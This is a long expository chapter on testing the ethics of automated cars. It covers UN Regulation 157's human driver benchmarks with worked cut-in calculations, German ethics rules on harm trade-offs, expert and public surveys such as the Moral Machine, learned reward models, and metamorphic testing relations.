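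## Model human drivers as exemplars in vehicle regulation

Vehicle regulators already compare automated cars with a model of a good human driver. Their rules are safety standards, not applications of virtue ethics, and don't assess character or motive. But they have the form of an exemplar oracle, in which a tester puts the model driver and the car in the same situation and fails the car if it does worse. They also show what happens when regulators have to define "a careful driver" in numbers.

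### The driver in UN Regulation No. 157

The United Nations' *UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) covers automated lane keeping systems, which can drive a car at up to 130 km/h on roads closed to pedestrians and cyclists. An active system must not cause any collision that is "reasonably foreseeable and preventable". An annex explains what "preventable" means in three situations: another vehicle cuts in, the vehicle ahead moves aside and reveals an obstacle, or the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly. The threshold is the simulated performance of a "competent and careful human driver". For a percept sequence p, the test is

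model driver avoids a collision after p ⇒ car avoids a collision after p

If the model driver crashes, the situation counts as unpreventable and the car is allowed to crash too. The test compares only outcomes, so the car can brake earlier or later than the model driver, and the tester needs no tolerance ε.

The annex offers two driver models as guidance, and in both the simulated driver can only brake. The first works in fixed steps. Once a car in the next lane wanders more than 0.375 metres from the centre of that lane, the driver takes 0.4 seconds to recognise a cut-in and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The driver brakes only if the time to collision (TTC), the gap divided by the difference in speed, is below 2 seconds. Deceleration then builds up over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, about 7.6 m/s².

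The second model, which researchers call the Fuzzy Safety Model, represents a driver who anticipates. It first checks whether the other car's sideways movement would bring it into the driver's path before the driver has gone past. If so, it calculates two scores between 0 and 1. The proactive score, PFS, reaches 1 when the gap is too short to stop in if the other car brakes hard. The critical score, CFS, rises above 0 when comfortable braking may no longer be enough to match the other car's speed in time. The deceleration in m/s² is

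4 × PFS if CFS = 0, and 4 + 2 × CFS if CFS > 0

Braking starts after a reaction time of 0.75 seconds and never exceeds 6 m/s².

### A cut-in at 90 km/h

Suppose the car under test is travelling at 25 m/s (90 km/h), and a car in the next lane is travelling at 15 m/s. When the slower car is 24 metres ahead, it starts moving sideways into the test car's lane at a steady 1 m/s. Both cars are 4.5 metres long and 2.1 metres wide, and they start in the middle of 3.5-metre lanes, so their sides are 1.4 metres apart. We chose these figures for illustration and did the calculations ourselves, using driver parameters from the regulation.

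The slower car leaves its wandering zone after 0.375 seconds, so the first model starts to brake at 1.525 seconds. By then the gap has shrunk by 15.25 metres and the TTC is below 0.9 seconds. While the braking builds up, the cars close by another 5.54 metres and the difference in speed falls from 10 to 7.72 m/s. Removing the rest at full braking takes 7.72² / (2 × 7.59) = 3.93 metres. The model therefore needs

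15.25 + 5.54 + 3.93 ≈ 24.7 metres

It has only 24, so it hits the other car with a speed difference of about 3.3 m/s (12 km/h), and the collision is unpreventable under this model.

The second model registers a risk immediately, before the other car leaves its wandering zone, because at 1 m/s the sideways gap would close in 1.4 seconds, while getting past would take (24 + 4.5 + 4.5) / 10 = 3.3 seconds. It starts to brake at 0.75 seconds. PFS is 1, so the model decelerates at 4 m/s² or more. Even at 4 m/s², it needs only 21.6 metres to match the other car's speed, which leaves a gap of at least 2.4 metres, so the collision is preventable.

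The annex gives neither model precedence, but the regulation's main text has a separate condition for cut-ins. If the slower car keeps its speed and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system must avoid a collision when

TTC > v / (2 × 6) + 0.35

Here v is the difference in speed in m/s, and the TTC is measured in seconds when the other car's front tyre is 0.3 metres over the lane line. In the example this happens after 1 second, when the gap is 14 metres and the TTC is 1.4 seconds. Because this is above the threshold of 1.18 seconds, the system must avoid the collision, and a car that crashes fails the test.

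| Standard | Smallest starting gap at which the car must avoid a collision | Verdict on a crash from 24 metres |
|---|---|---|
| First driver model | 24.7 metres | pass |
| Second driver model | below 24 metres | fail |
| Condition in the main text | 21.8 metres | fail |

### How careful are the models?

*Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman, 2024) tested whether the two models fit their name by comparing them with real drivers in near-crashes. The data came from a project that recorded more than 3,000 American volunteers for two years. From 685 cut-in events, the researchers and an earlier student project selected 38 near-crashes in which an undistracted driver had braked and the video showed the other vehicle clearly enough to reconstruct its path.

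For each event, they removed the human driver's braking and ran each model in its place, keeping the car at a constant speed until the model braked. The other vehicle repeated its original movement. Without any braking, 24 of the 38 events ended in a crash.

The first model braked in 34 events. It braked later than the human in 27 of them, with a median delay of 0.5 seconds across all 34, and crashed in three where the human had avoided a crash. The second model never crashed. It braked earlier than the human in 28 of the 38 events, with a median lead of 0.7 seconds, and was more than 2 seconds ahead in five. In one case it braked for a vehicle two lanes away.

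Olleja and colleagues attribute the first model's three crashes to its fixed delays. In each crash, the other vehicle moved sideways relatively fast. During the model's 1.15 seconds of perception and reaction, a car drifting at 0.5 m/s moves less than 0.6 metres, but a car swerving at 2 m/s moves 2.3 metres (our arithmetic) and may already be in front. Human drivers react faster when a situation is more urgent, at least in rear-end conflicts, but the model has no measure of urgency.

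The sample favours the humans in one respect, because it contains only events that ended without a crash. A model of equal skill could crash in a few of these and avoid a crash in others where the human crashed, but the sample excludes those others. This probably doesn't explain the result, since only three of the original 685 events were crashes. Other features of the sample favour the models. Two thirds of the drivers were under 35, and the recording system mostly flagged drivers who had braked or swerved hard, which leaves out people who saw the danger early. Olleja and colleagues think their drivers were average or worse. If so, a model of a competent and careful driver should have reacted before them, but the first model usually reacted after them. The researchers conclude that the first model seems to be neither competent nor careful, while the second may be too careful.

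An overcautious exemplar makes the test too strict. If the model brakes when another car wobbles harmlessly, and that car happens to swerve a second later, the model avoids a crash that no careful human could have avoided. The crash then counts as preventable under the regulation. An earlier study by Mattas and colleagues found that, in everyday motorway traffic, the second model often reacted to vehicles that never crossed the lane line.

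Olleja and colleagues suggest that an automated car should generally brake neither later nor earlier than a good benchmark. The test would then measure the car's distance from the exemplar instead of applying a one-sided test to outcomes. Early braking can surprise the driver behind, so there is a reason to limit it, but a safety test shouldn't fail a car for detecting a real swerve sooner than any human could. A tester could instead count unnecessary braking as a separate fault. The study covers 38 cut-ins on fairly straight American roads, so it doesn't establish how well the models perform in the other two situations. Industry partners, including Volvo Cars, paid for part of the work.

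### Waymo's unimpaired driver

In 2024, Engström and colleagues at Waymo presented the company's own reference driver, NIEON ("Non-Impaired road user with their Eyes ON the conflict"). As Olleja and colleagues describe it, the model treats a driver's response as a change of belief that begins when events violate the driver's expectations. In the cut-in example, the driver expects the slower car to stay in its lane and revises that belief as the car moves across. A sudden swerve is stronger evidence than a slow drift, so this approach could account for urgency, which the first UN model does not. Olleja and colleagues recommend considering it for future benchmarks, but they did not test it on their near-crashes.

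The name describes a driver who is alert and looking in the right direction. This is a demanding standard compared with real traffic, where some drivers are tired, drunk or looking at their phones. But it is less than most people mean by a careful driver, since an alert driver who is watching the road can still follow the car ahead too closely.

Waymo also develops cars that such a model may be used to judge. A company benefits if its exemplar reacts slightly late, and even an honest team has to choose parameters that affect its own results. A regulator that wanted to adopt NIEON could ask an independent group to run it on near-crashes that Waymo hadn't used to build the model, as Olleja and colleagues did with the UN models.

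### The standard in 2026

The UN is extending the human standard from lane keeping to automated driving in general. In June 2026 its vehicle standards forum approved rules for fully automated driving systems, according to UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026). A notice dated July 30 from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months to object to the draft regulation, provisionally numbered 185. The regulation will take effect at the end of that period unless more than a fifth of the countries object.

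The draft requires automated systems to be no less safe than a "competent and careful human driver". A parallel draft, the Global Technical Regulation, sets the same minimum, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* (2026). However, session reports reproduced in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026) describe rules that rely more on the company's safety management, its documented safety case and monitoring on the road than on strict pass/fail tests. The exemplar remains the standard, but manufacturers take on much of the work of showing that their cars meet it.

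Section 2 of Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, headed *Statement of safety principles* (2024), requires the Secretary of State to write principles for assessing whether a vehicle can drive itself safely. The principles must aim to make authorised vehicles at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and to make British roads safer overall. For the first aim, a tester can compare one run with what a careful driver would have done, but only accident statistics can show whether the roads have become safer.

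The Act leaves open whether the standard should be equivalent or higher. In June 2026 the Department for Transport published draft principles for consultation in *Automated Vehicles* (2026), which proposed "equivalent". In its earlier *Statement of Safety Principles Call for Evidence*, the UK Government planned the secondary legislation for the second half of 2027.

### Why a human standard?

The Department for Transport argues that a careful and competent driver is better than the average one, because the average includes people who are distracted, impaired or drunk. Cars that meet the careful and competent standard should therefore make the roads safer. The Department also points out that nobody has defined a measurable standard above this one. When it asked for suggestions, people proposed many of the same behaviours for the higher standard as for the lower one.

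It also argues that a stricter British rule would add to the international requirements and slow authorisation, and that every year of delay postpones any life-saving benefit of the technology. One respondent warned that very cautious cars might provoke human drivers into driving aggressively.

Critics replied that the standard is too low for a machine with better sensors, and that people may not accept cars that are only as good as a careful human. In an earlier consultation, 56% of respondents supported the human standard and 39% opposed it. The department cites Waymo research that found 85% fewer serious-injury crashes over 56.7 million miles without a human driver. It takes this as evidence that current cars outperform the average driver, though the research comes from one company in the United States. The research doesn't show how the cars compare with a careful driver, so it doesn't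 show that the "equivalent" standard is too easy to meet.

The argument about delay is strongest when a stricter standard would delay cars that are already safer than the drivers they would replace. It is weaker if companies could meet the stricter standard soon at little cost. The department's complaint that nobody can measure a higher standard also applies to the one it chose, because the first UN model of a competent and careful driver crashed in situations where ordinary drivers didn't.

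In public workshops the department commissioned, participants found "careful and competent" somewhat ambiguous but could easily describe the behaviour they meant. One suggested using the advanced driving exam as the benchmark, and others liked the idea. The exam would replace an imagined driver with standards that examiners already use to assess drivers.

### What the model drivers leave out

Neither UN model includes steering, so neither can serve as an exemplar for making way for an ambulance. The regulation covers emergency vehicles with rules instead. The system must obey national traffic law and may leave its lane to open a corridor only where the law or common practice requires it, keeping a sufficient distance from other vehicles as it does so. In the tight-space version of the ambulance example, this seems to rule out scraping the neighbouring car, however ill the patient is. The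 regulation also gives an approaching emergency vehicle as an example of an event that triggers a request for the human driver to take over, which cannot work in an empty taxi.

Courtesy is also missing. Reddy, Nassif and colleagues (2024) criticise scenario-based tests for concentrating on collisions and neglecting driving behaviour as a whole in *Towards a Universal Evaluation Model for Careful and Competent Autonomous Driving*. A survey, *The Application of Driver Models in the Safety Assessment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), interprets "careful" as timely awareness of risk and "competent" as excellent driving capability, best measured in critical situations. A car could meet both definitions without ever letting another driver merge. The British standard could be broader, since some people who responded to the government said a careful and competent driver also interacts well with other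 road users.

The UN models don't help with choices between harms either. The regulation requires a system to avoid a collision if it can do so safely "without causing another one", but doesn't specify what the system should do when every option leads to a collision. The preventability test also treats all collisions alike. A car that brakes late and hits the vehicle ahead at 40 km/h gets the same result as one that hits it at 12 km/h, although a utilitarian oracle would give them different verdicts.

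Judging a car against a human exemplar can also excuse a crash that a machine could have prevented. Suppose the slower car in the cut-in example starts to move across when it is only 16 metres ahead. Both model drivers crash, and the condition in the main text doesn't apply because the TTC at the lane line is only 0.6 seconds. But a car that started to brake after half a second, with the first model's brakes, would need only 14.5 metres (our arithmetic). According to the annex, automated systems may prevent some collisions that are unpreventable by human standards, but the test still treats those collisions as unpreventable. Read literally, though, the general duty to avoid any collision that the system can safely avoid would fail a car that could have stopped in time but didn't. Like a reference action, that duty compares the car with the best it could have done, so it can set a stricter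 standard than any human exemplar.

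## Where the values come from: law, experts and the public

Regulators had to choose reaction times and braking rates before anyone could test a car against a careful driver. Testers who use a different oracle also need a source for its values or priorities. Akintunde and colleagues chose the numbers for their ambulance example themselves. For real tests, they suggest extracting an ethical model from laws and policies, or learning one from examples that experts and other stakeholders provide.

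### The German rules

Germany's Ethics Commission on Automated and Connected Driving (2017) wrote 20 rules for driverless and partly automated cars. A former judge of the Federal Constitutional Court chaired it, and its members included lawyers, philosophers, engineers, an auxiliary bishop and executives from Daimler and Volkswagen. Three of the rules concern choices between harms:

- Rule 7 requires a car to accept damage to animals or property if this prevents injury to people.
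- Rule 8 states that nobody can program a car to decide between one human life and another in an ethically unquestionable way.
- Rule 9 forbids distinguishing between possible victims by age, gender, or physical or mental constitution. It also forbids "offsetting" victims against each other, but allows that general programming to reduce the number of injuries may be justifiable.

Rule 7 is the easiest to turn into an oracle. In a rulebook, the tester ranks "injure nobody" above "hit no animals" and "damage no property". If each action instead gets a single number, the penalty for injuring someone has to outweigh any property damage in the tests, which the 2023 values don't ensure.

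Either translation loses something. A strict priority treats a bruise as worse than the destruction of a house, and the rule does not specify how to compare a small risk of a bruise with the certain loss of the house. Property damage can also injure people later, as in the Commission's examples of an oil spill from a road tanker and the collapse of a city's power grid. An oracle that counts only people hit by the car would pass a car that rams the tanker to avoid grazing a cyclist. The Commission kept the rule because it is technically feasible and should reduce accidents the most in most cases. That is a good reason to build the rule into a car, which has a fraction of a second to decide, but a weaker reason to use it in testing, where there is time to simulate the spill.

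In the tight-space version of the ambulance example, the verdict depends on what counts as an injury. If the delay would make the patient's condition worse, rule 7 requires the car to scrape the vehicle next to it, but the UN regulation on lane keeping seems to forbid this. Official rules may therefore give a tester two conflicting verdicts.

The ban on distinguishing by age or gender requires an action's value to stay the same when the pedestrian's age changes, without specifying what that value is. A tester can check this by comparing two runs. *Moral Testing of Autonomous Driving Systems* (Tang, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) builds oracles from moral principles in this way.

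### May a car count its victims?

If a car must hit either one person or five, the ban on offsetting seems to leave the options unranked, while the permission to reduce injuries seems to favour hitting one. The Commission reconciles the two by asking whether anyone knows who the victims will be. The Commission follows a 2006 ruling of the Constitutional Court, which held that the state may not sacrifice innocent people to save others, because this would turn them into mere instruments. Engineers writing software, however, don't know who will be in danger. If their program reduces the risk to every road user equally, it is in everyone's interest, including that of the people it later fails to save. The Commission compares this to compulsory vaccination, which harms a few people whom nobody can identify beforehand.

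Christoph Lütge, a member of the Commission, makes the same distinction in *World's first ethical guidelines for automated driving*, an interview with the Technical University of Munich (TUM). We can identify the passengers in a hijacked plane, but not the future victims of a program. One could object that when the program runs, the person on the left of the road is as identifiable as a passenger. The Commission's argument works only if the engineers' earlier choice is the one that matters.

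A tester therefore can't tell from a single run whether a car complies. Suppose pedestrians, cyclists and passengers each face a yearly risk of death of 4 in a million (an illustrative figure). A program that lowers all three risks to 3 would be acceptable. Another program might lower the risk to 1 for pedestrians and 3 for passengers but raise it to 5 for cyclists. If the groups are equally large, both programs save the same number of lives, but the second protects the other groups by putting cyclists in more danger. Either program might produce a trace in which the car hits one person instead of five, so the tester needs the results of many runs, sorted by type of road user.

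The Commission could not agree on what to do when several people are already in imminent danger and the only question is how many to save, and it recommended further study. An oracle based on its rules should give an inconclusive verdict in these cases.

Four years later, Germany passed a law on autonomous driving. It requires an accident-avoidance system that gives human life the highest priority and doesn't weigh lives by personal characteristics, according to *The German Act on Autonomous Driving* (Kriebitz, Max and Lütge, 2022). The paper points out that the law doesn't define personal characteristics, so it is unclear whether a car may treat a jaywalker differently from someone crossing legally. The law also doesn't clearly state whether a car may take the number of victims into account. *How to Regulate Moral Dilemmas Involving Self-Driving Cars* describes the law's approach as the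 "(non-)regulation" of moral dilemmas.

International standards offer even less. The International Organization for Standardization's guidance on the ethics of driverless cars, *Road traffic safety (RTS)* (2023), contains "protocol guidelines" against which companies can certify themselves, to show that they considered the ethical issues during design. It sets no requirements for the outcomes of ethical decisions, so a company could meet the guidelines whether or not its car blocks ambulances.

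Laws bind manufacturers in a way that a tester's own opinion does not, but they can be unjust and they differ between countries. Courts also distinguish unlawful acts from culpable ones, which a pass or fail verdict does not do. The Commission notes that under German law a driver who kills one person to save several acts unlawfully but not necessarily culpably. A judge can excuse the driver afterwards, in light of the circumstances. A tester could record "wrong but excusable" as a separate verdict, but nobody has written rules for when it would apply to a car.

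### Asking the experts

In 2000, Colin Allen, Gary Varner and Jason Zinser discussed a Moral Turing Test. In Alan Turing's original test, a judge converses with a person and a machine without knowing which is which, and the machine passes if the judge can't tell them apart. In the moral version, the conversation is about ethics, or the judge compares descriptions of what each did. A machine could fail this test by behaving noticeably better than people do, so Allen, Varner and Zinser considered asking the judge which of the two behaved less morally.

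Michael and Susan Leigh Anderson set a higher standard with their Ethical Turing Test. As Akintunde and colleagues describe it, a system passes if it performs as an ethical expert would. In practice, the tester gives experts and the machine the same cases and checks the machine's answers against the experts'. The tester needs no formula, but has to decide who counts as an expert and what to do when experts disagree.

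Thomas Arnold and Matthias Scheutz objected to moral Turing tests in 2016 because convincing a judge by imitating moral talk doesn't show that a machine makes decisions in an accountable way. They wanted developers to verify how a system reaches its decisions. An oracle that judges driving instead of conversation avoids part of this objection, because a car that blocks an ambulance can't change the verdict with a persuasive explanation. The rest still applies to a black-box test, since matching an expert's decisions on 50 streets doesn't show why the car made them or what it will do on the next street. The tester can at least make the oracle accountable by publishing the values it uses.

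Experts on automated driving don't always think a car should obey the law. In *Reasons and Principles for Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios*, Suryana, Calvert and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 specialists in automated vehicles, 12 from universities and six from industry. The researchers showed them a car stuck behind a slow cyclist, with a passenger late for a meeting, an empty opposite lane and a double yellow line that the car may not legally cross. The specialists consistently put safety first but were flexible about obeying the rules. The researchers conclude that a car may deviate from the law when strict compliance would undermine important values and the car can justify the deviation. A tester can encode safety before legality as a priority between two rules, but flexibility is harder to encode because somebody still has to decide how long the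 car must wait behind the cyclist before it may cross the line.

### Philosophers judge a parent at a yellow light

*Morality on the road* (2025) measured how experts in ethics weigh the considerations behind all three oracles. It tested the Agent-Deed-Consequence model, in which people judge an act by the person's character and intentions, whether the act follows the rules, and its outcome. The researchers surveyed people with at least a master's degree in philosophy, recruited through a mailing list and North American philosophy departments. The final sample was 274 people, after 32 were excluded for giving the same answer throughout.

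In one story, a parent who is late taking a child to school reaches a yellow light. The parent is caring or abusive, stops or speeds up, and arrives on time or has a minor accident, which gives eight versions. A second story, about driving a cat to the vet, also has eight. Each participant read one version of each story and rated what the driver did from 1 (not at all acceptable) to 10 (completely acceptable).

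All three factors affected the ratings. Across both stories, following the rules explained about 10% of the variation, the driver's character 5% and the outcome 4%. The full statistical model explained only about 8% of the variation in the cat story, so the researchers repeated the analysis with the school story alone. In that analysis, the rules explained 12%, character 15% and the outcome 4%. Oddly, the test statistic was larger for the rules than for character, so it's unclear from this study which of the two matters more.

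The factors also interacted. The table shows the average ratings in the school story.

| | Speeds up at the light | Stops at the light |
|---|---|---|
| Abusive parent | 2.87 | 4.67 |
| Caring parent | 4.59 | 7.77 |

Stopping at the light raised the rating by 1.80 points for the abusive parent and by 3.18 for the caring one. If the two factors were additive, the caring parent who stops would have scored 6.39 instead of 7.77 (our arithmetic). The researchers suggest giving each factor a value between 0 and 1 and a weight when programming cars, but an objective function that only adds the weighted values would miss this interaction. The ratings also don't provide a value for a driverless car that stops, because a parent who stops scores 4.67 or 7.77 depending on how they treat their child, a factor that doesn't apply to a car.

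The researchers had expected virtue ethicists to give more weight to character, deontologists to rules and utilitarians to outcomes. They found no such differences, and suggest that moral judgements about traffic may have a universal core. The evidence for this is thin. They sorted participants into the three groups by their answers to 11 short questions, and only 37 counted as deontologists. The 159 virtue ethicists agreed with the utilitarian statements more strongly than the 78 utilitarians did (5.93 against 5.53 on a 7-point scale), and with the deontological statements more strongly than the deontologists did (5.47 against 5.15). The groups differ mainly in how readily their members agree with everything, so comparing them is a poor test of whether theory affects judgement.

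The stories also described what happened rather than what was likely to happen, so a driver's bad luck may have lowered the ratings. Eric Schwitzgebel and Fiery Cushman found in 2012 that the order in which trained philosophers read moral dilemmas affected their judgements about as much as it affected other people's. The traffic study randomised the order of the stories, which keeps order effects from favouring one version but doesn't remove them from individual ratings.

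### The Moral Machine

The largest survey of public opinion on the subject was the Moral Machine, a website where visitors decided whom a driverless car with failed brakes should kill. It collected 40 million decisions from 233 countries and territories (Takemoto, 2026, *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models*), and its results were published in 2018. The scenarios varied nine factors, including the number of people, their age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally.

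Visitors had to choose one group or the other, and couldn't answer that the options were equal or that they didn't know. Researchers therefore can't tell indifference from disagreement in the data, as with the crowd's preferences between trajectories. Every outcome was also certain, which is rarely true on a road.

For each factor, the researchers calculated the average change in the probability of being spared. A figure of 0.2 for youth could mean that everyone spares the younger person 60% of the time, or that a fifth of people always do and the rest choose at random (our arithmetic). A tester who turns 0.2 into an Obj value treats these two populations as the same. The figure also measures how often people choose to spare the young, not how much worse they think it is to kill them.

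The preferences also varied by culture. The preference for sparing the young was much weaker in the countries the researchers grouped as "Eastern" than elsewhere. A worldwide average may therefore not match any country's view. In Germany, an oracle could not use several of these preferences even if everyone shared them, because rule 9 forbids distinguishing by age, gender or physical constitution.

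LaCroix (2022), in *Moral Dilemmas for Moral Machines*, argues that using such dilemmas to validate a car's decisions misapplies philosophical thought experiments and misunderstands their purpose. Philosophers usually invent a dilemma to test a principle, removing everything else that might affect the answer. They don't assume that the most popular answer is correct. A tester can still use dilemmas as philosophers do, to find out what an ethical model implies, as the 2023 proposal does by searching for situations where duties conflict.

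### Language models and the human average

A language model could supply verdicts far more cheaply than a panel of people. Takemoto tested 75 configurations of such models on up to 10,000 Moral Machine scenarios each. For each model, he calculated the effect of each of the nine factors and then measured the distance D between these nine numbers and the human averages. Larger models were closer to people:

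D ∝ S^(−0.10)

where S is the number of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside the model. A model ten times as large was about 21% closer, so halving the distance would take roughly a thousandfold increase in size (our arithmetic). Size explained half the variation. Models that reason at length before answering were also closer, especially among the smaller ones. For commercial models, Takemoto had to rely on published estimates of size.

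These results don't show that large models make better judges, because matching the human average is useful in an oracle only if that average is the right standard. The distance gives all nine factors equal weight, so a deviation on gender counts as much as an equal deviation on the number of lives. If the human average favours one gender even slightly, a model that ignores gender, as the German rule requires, scores worse for it.

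### Learning values from feedback

Mbrice, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *The Ethical Decision Head*, used human preferences to train a program to make ethical decisions for a car. They wrote 200 scenarios in which a collision is unavoidable and the car can hold its course, swerve left or swerve right. The correct answer in the utilitarian version was the action that harmed the fewest pedestrians, and in the Kantian version it was always to hold the course.

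Two raters with no training in ethics saw pairs of trajectories and chose the more ethical one. From their choices, the researchers trained a reward model, which gives each action a score R. The probability that a rater prefers A to B is

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(R(A) − R(B))))

The driving program then learned to choose actions with high scores. These scores made up 70% of its reward, and fixed safety constraints made up the other 30%.

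With this feedback, the utilitarian program answered 17 of the 40 test scenarios correctly (42.5%). It never swerved left, although that was correct in half of all 200 scenarios. When the researchers removed the feedback and trained the program directly on the harm to pedestrians, its accuracy peaked at 90.3%. The two figures may not be comparable, because no score out of 40 equals 90.3%; 36 correct answers give 90% and 37 give 92.5% (our arithmetic).

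Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice over saving the most people, and that the program learned this from them. Another explanation is that the reward model learned very little. A preference for self-sacrifice doesn't obviously explain why the program would swerve right but never left, and the researchers report that the reward model overfitted to noise in the ratings. They also acknowledge that two raters are too few to distinguish a common human preference from one person's habits.

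The Kantian version was only a check that the training worked, since a program that ignores the road and always holds its course gets every answer right. It is also a doubtful reading of Kant. The researchers justify holding course by the duty never to use people merely as means, but a car that swerves away from five people and hits a sixth doesn't use the sixth person, since it would have swerved even if nobody had been there.

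Suppose a tester uses a well-trained reward model as Obj. The formula above then gives the shortfall a precise meaning:

Obj(ref) − Obj(a) = ln( P / (1 − P) )

where P is the probability that a rater prefers the reference action, ref, to the observed action a. A tolerance ε of 1 passes the car unless more than about 73% of raters would prefer the reference. The shortfall measures how much raters agree, not how much harm was done. If 95% of them prefer a slightly shorter scratch, the longer scratch has a shortfall of 2.9. If 55% would save the patient in the ambulance at the cost of a wrecked car, letting the patient die has a shortfall of 0.2 (illustrative percentages). The car fails for the scratch and passes for the death.

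A learned model can still help by filtering thousands of runs down to a few hundred for people to review. I would not let it issue final verdicts, especially if the manufacturer trained the car on similar ratings. The car and the oracle would then share mistakes, and the car would pass because of them.

### What one rejected verdict rules out

The tester in the 2023 proposal's loop also learns values from people, but from the verdicts that reviewers reject. The learning module refits the ethical model to these counter-examples.

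Suppose blocking the ambulance has the value −x, damaging a car −0.5 and hitting a person −2. The tester starts with x = 1 and ε = 0.6. In the tight space, a car that blocks the ambulance to avoid a scrape falls short by 0.5, which is less than ε, so it passes. The reviewers think it should fail.

For the car to fail, x − 0.5 must exceed ε. The tester can achieve this by raising x above 1.1, lowering ε below 0.5, or reducing the penalty for the scrape below 0.4. One rejected verdict rules out many combinations of values but doesn't show which value was wrong.

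If the tester keeps ε at 0.6 and raises x to 1.5, the blocking car fails as the reviewers wanted. But now a car that hits a pedestrian to clear the lane falls short by only 0.5, and it passes. Correcting one verdict has broken another, which the reviewers had accepted. The two verdicts together limit x from both sides:

| Verdict the reviewers want | Condition | With ε = 0.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Blocking the ambulance to avoid a scrape: fail | x − 0.5 > ε | x > 1.1 |
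| Hitting a pedestrian to make way: fail | 2 − x > ε | x < 1.4 |

Adding the two conditions gives 1.5 > 2ε, so the tolerance ε must be below 0.75. Otherwise, no penalty for blocking produces both verdicts. The tester can therefore get an upper limit on ε from the two verdicts, without asking the reviewers for a number.

The next test should be one whose verdict depends on which of the remaining values of x is used. If the tester has already given a larger dent a penalty of 0.65, a car that blocks the ambulance to avoid that dent fails only if x is above 1.25, the midpoint of the range. The reviewers' answer therefore rules out half the range, whether they pass or fail the car.

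Sometimes no values fit the reviewers' verdicts. For example, the reviewers might want the blocking car to pass if the patient has a broken wrist and to fail if the patient's heart has stopped. The deontological template gives blocking the same value in both cases, so x − 0.5 would have to be both above ε and not above it. The tester then has to either split "blocking the ambulance" into two actions or use the utilitarian template, whose value also depends on the environment.

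The same contradiction appears when one reviewer makes a slip, or when a residents' association wants the car to fail a test that an insurer wants it to pass. Asking the reviewer again can reveal a slip. A compromise between the association and the insurer may produce a model that neither accepts, which is one reason to let each group learn its own model, as Akintunde and colleagues propose.

### From "is" to "ought"

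David Hume noticed in the eighteenth century that writers on morality often move from statements about what is the case to statements about what ought to be, without explaining the step. Treating a verdict as wrong because reviewers reject it skips the same step, since their rejection is a fact about the reviewers. A neighbourhood could agree unanimously that its cars need not make way for ambulances from the poorer district across the river, and the loop would then produce an oracle that passes cars that don't make way. Statutes and survey averages are also facts, and neither is enough to show what a car ought to do.

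Akintunde and colleagues can reply that their tool is meant to support discussion, not to establish who is right. On this view, "fail" means "this car departs from what this group asked for", a factual claim that needs no step from "is" to "ought". The reply is sound as long as people use the verdicts that way, but not once a regulator refuses a permit because a car failed. The regulator then needs a reason why that group's standard should bind everyone else.

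The loop could come closer to supplying such reasons if it also prompted reviewers to reconsider their judgements. John Rawls described moral reasoning as a search for "reflective equilibrium", in which people revise their principles to fit their judgements about cases, and their judgements to fit their principles. The 2023 loop revises only the model. A tester could show the neighbourhood's reviewers that they fail a car for blocking their own ambulances but pass it for blocking ambulances from across the river, and ask them what difference justifies this.

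## Oracles that compare two runs instead of using a reference

A tester can sometimes show that a program is wrong without knowing the right answer. Suppose a program calculates sines and the tester has no table to check it against. The sine of x always equals the sine of π − x, so the tester can run the program once with 1.2 and once with π − 1.2. If the program returns 0.932 and 0.926, at least one answer is wrong, though the tester can't tell which.

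Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. The first run is the source test, the run derived from it is the follow-up test, and the relation that must hold between them is a metamorphic relation. *Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for programs whose output is hard to check. One of its examples is a program that finds the shortest path through a network. Comparing the program's answer with every possible path would take too long, but if all the links run both ways, the shortest path from A to B must be as long as the one from B to A.

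A program that returns 0 for every input also passes the sine test, so satisfying a relation doesn't prove that a program is correct. Using several different relations helps. In their review *Metamorphic Testing*, Chen, Kuo and colleagues (2018) report an experiment on six programs in which an average of three to six varied relations per program revealed at least 90% of the faults that an oracle could detect. Nobody can calculate such a percentage for ethical driving, because there is no agreed oracle to compare with.

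### Agreeing on a comparison

A paramedic and an insurer may never agree on whether a car should scrape its neighbour to help a patient with a broken wrist. They could still agree that a car willing to do this for a broken wrist should also do it for a stopped heart. Suppose the radio message includes the patient's condition, and scenarios s₁ and s₂ differ only in that the patient in s₂ is in greater danger. The relation is

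car makes way in s₁ ⇒ car makes way in s₂

The tester doesn't need a reference action and doesn't have to assign values to dents and delays or rank the two options. Another relation could require the car to respond the same way whichever district the ambulance comes from. This would expose a car that ignores ambulances from across the river, even if the local reviewers are happy with it.

Engineers already use such relations for ordinary driving. *DeepTest* (2017) assumes that a car's steering angle should stay nearly the same when the tester changes the weather in a camera image. Requiring identical angles causes false alarms over harmless variation, but a loose limit misses real faults. The tester therefore still needs the tolerance ε, now as a limit on the difference between two runs.

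A relation that seems purely technical can also have ethical consequences. *Constrained Co-evolutionary Metamorphic Differential Testing for Autonomous Systems with an Interpretability Approach* (2025) includes a relation that requires a car avoiding an obstacle to steer the same way when the tester adds other road users. Read literally, this relation fails a car that changes course to avoid a pedestrian the tester has put in its way.

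### Four moral relations

Tang and colleagues proposed four relations for collisions that a car can't avoid, drawing on the German rules, the Moral Machine and psychological theories of values. In the table, T(s) is the trace the car produces in scenario s, N(s) is the scenario's ordinary features, such as speed, and G(s) is its protected features, such as a pedestrian's age, gender, skin tone or height. The names and some of the symbols are ours.

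| Relation | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Equal treatment | If only protected features differ, the car behaves identically | N(s₁) = N(s₂) and G(s₁) ≠ G(s₂) ⇒ T(s₁) = T(s₂) |
| Humans before animals | If a human and an animal are present, the car is less likely to hit the human | Pr(hits human) < Pr(hits animal) |
| Fewest casualties | If one lane has fewer people (n₁) than the other (n₂), casualties don't exceed the smaller number | n₁ < n₂ ⇒ casualties(T(s)) ≤ n₁ |
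| Protecting the law-abiding | If pedestrians in lane 1 break traffic rules and those in lane 2 obey them, the car is more likely to hit someone in lane 1 | Pr(hits human in lane 1) > Pr(hits human in lane 2) |

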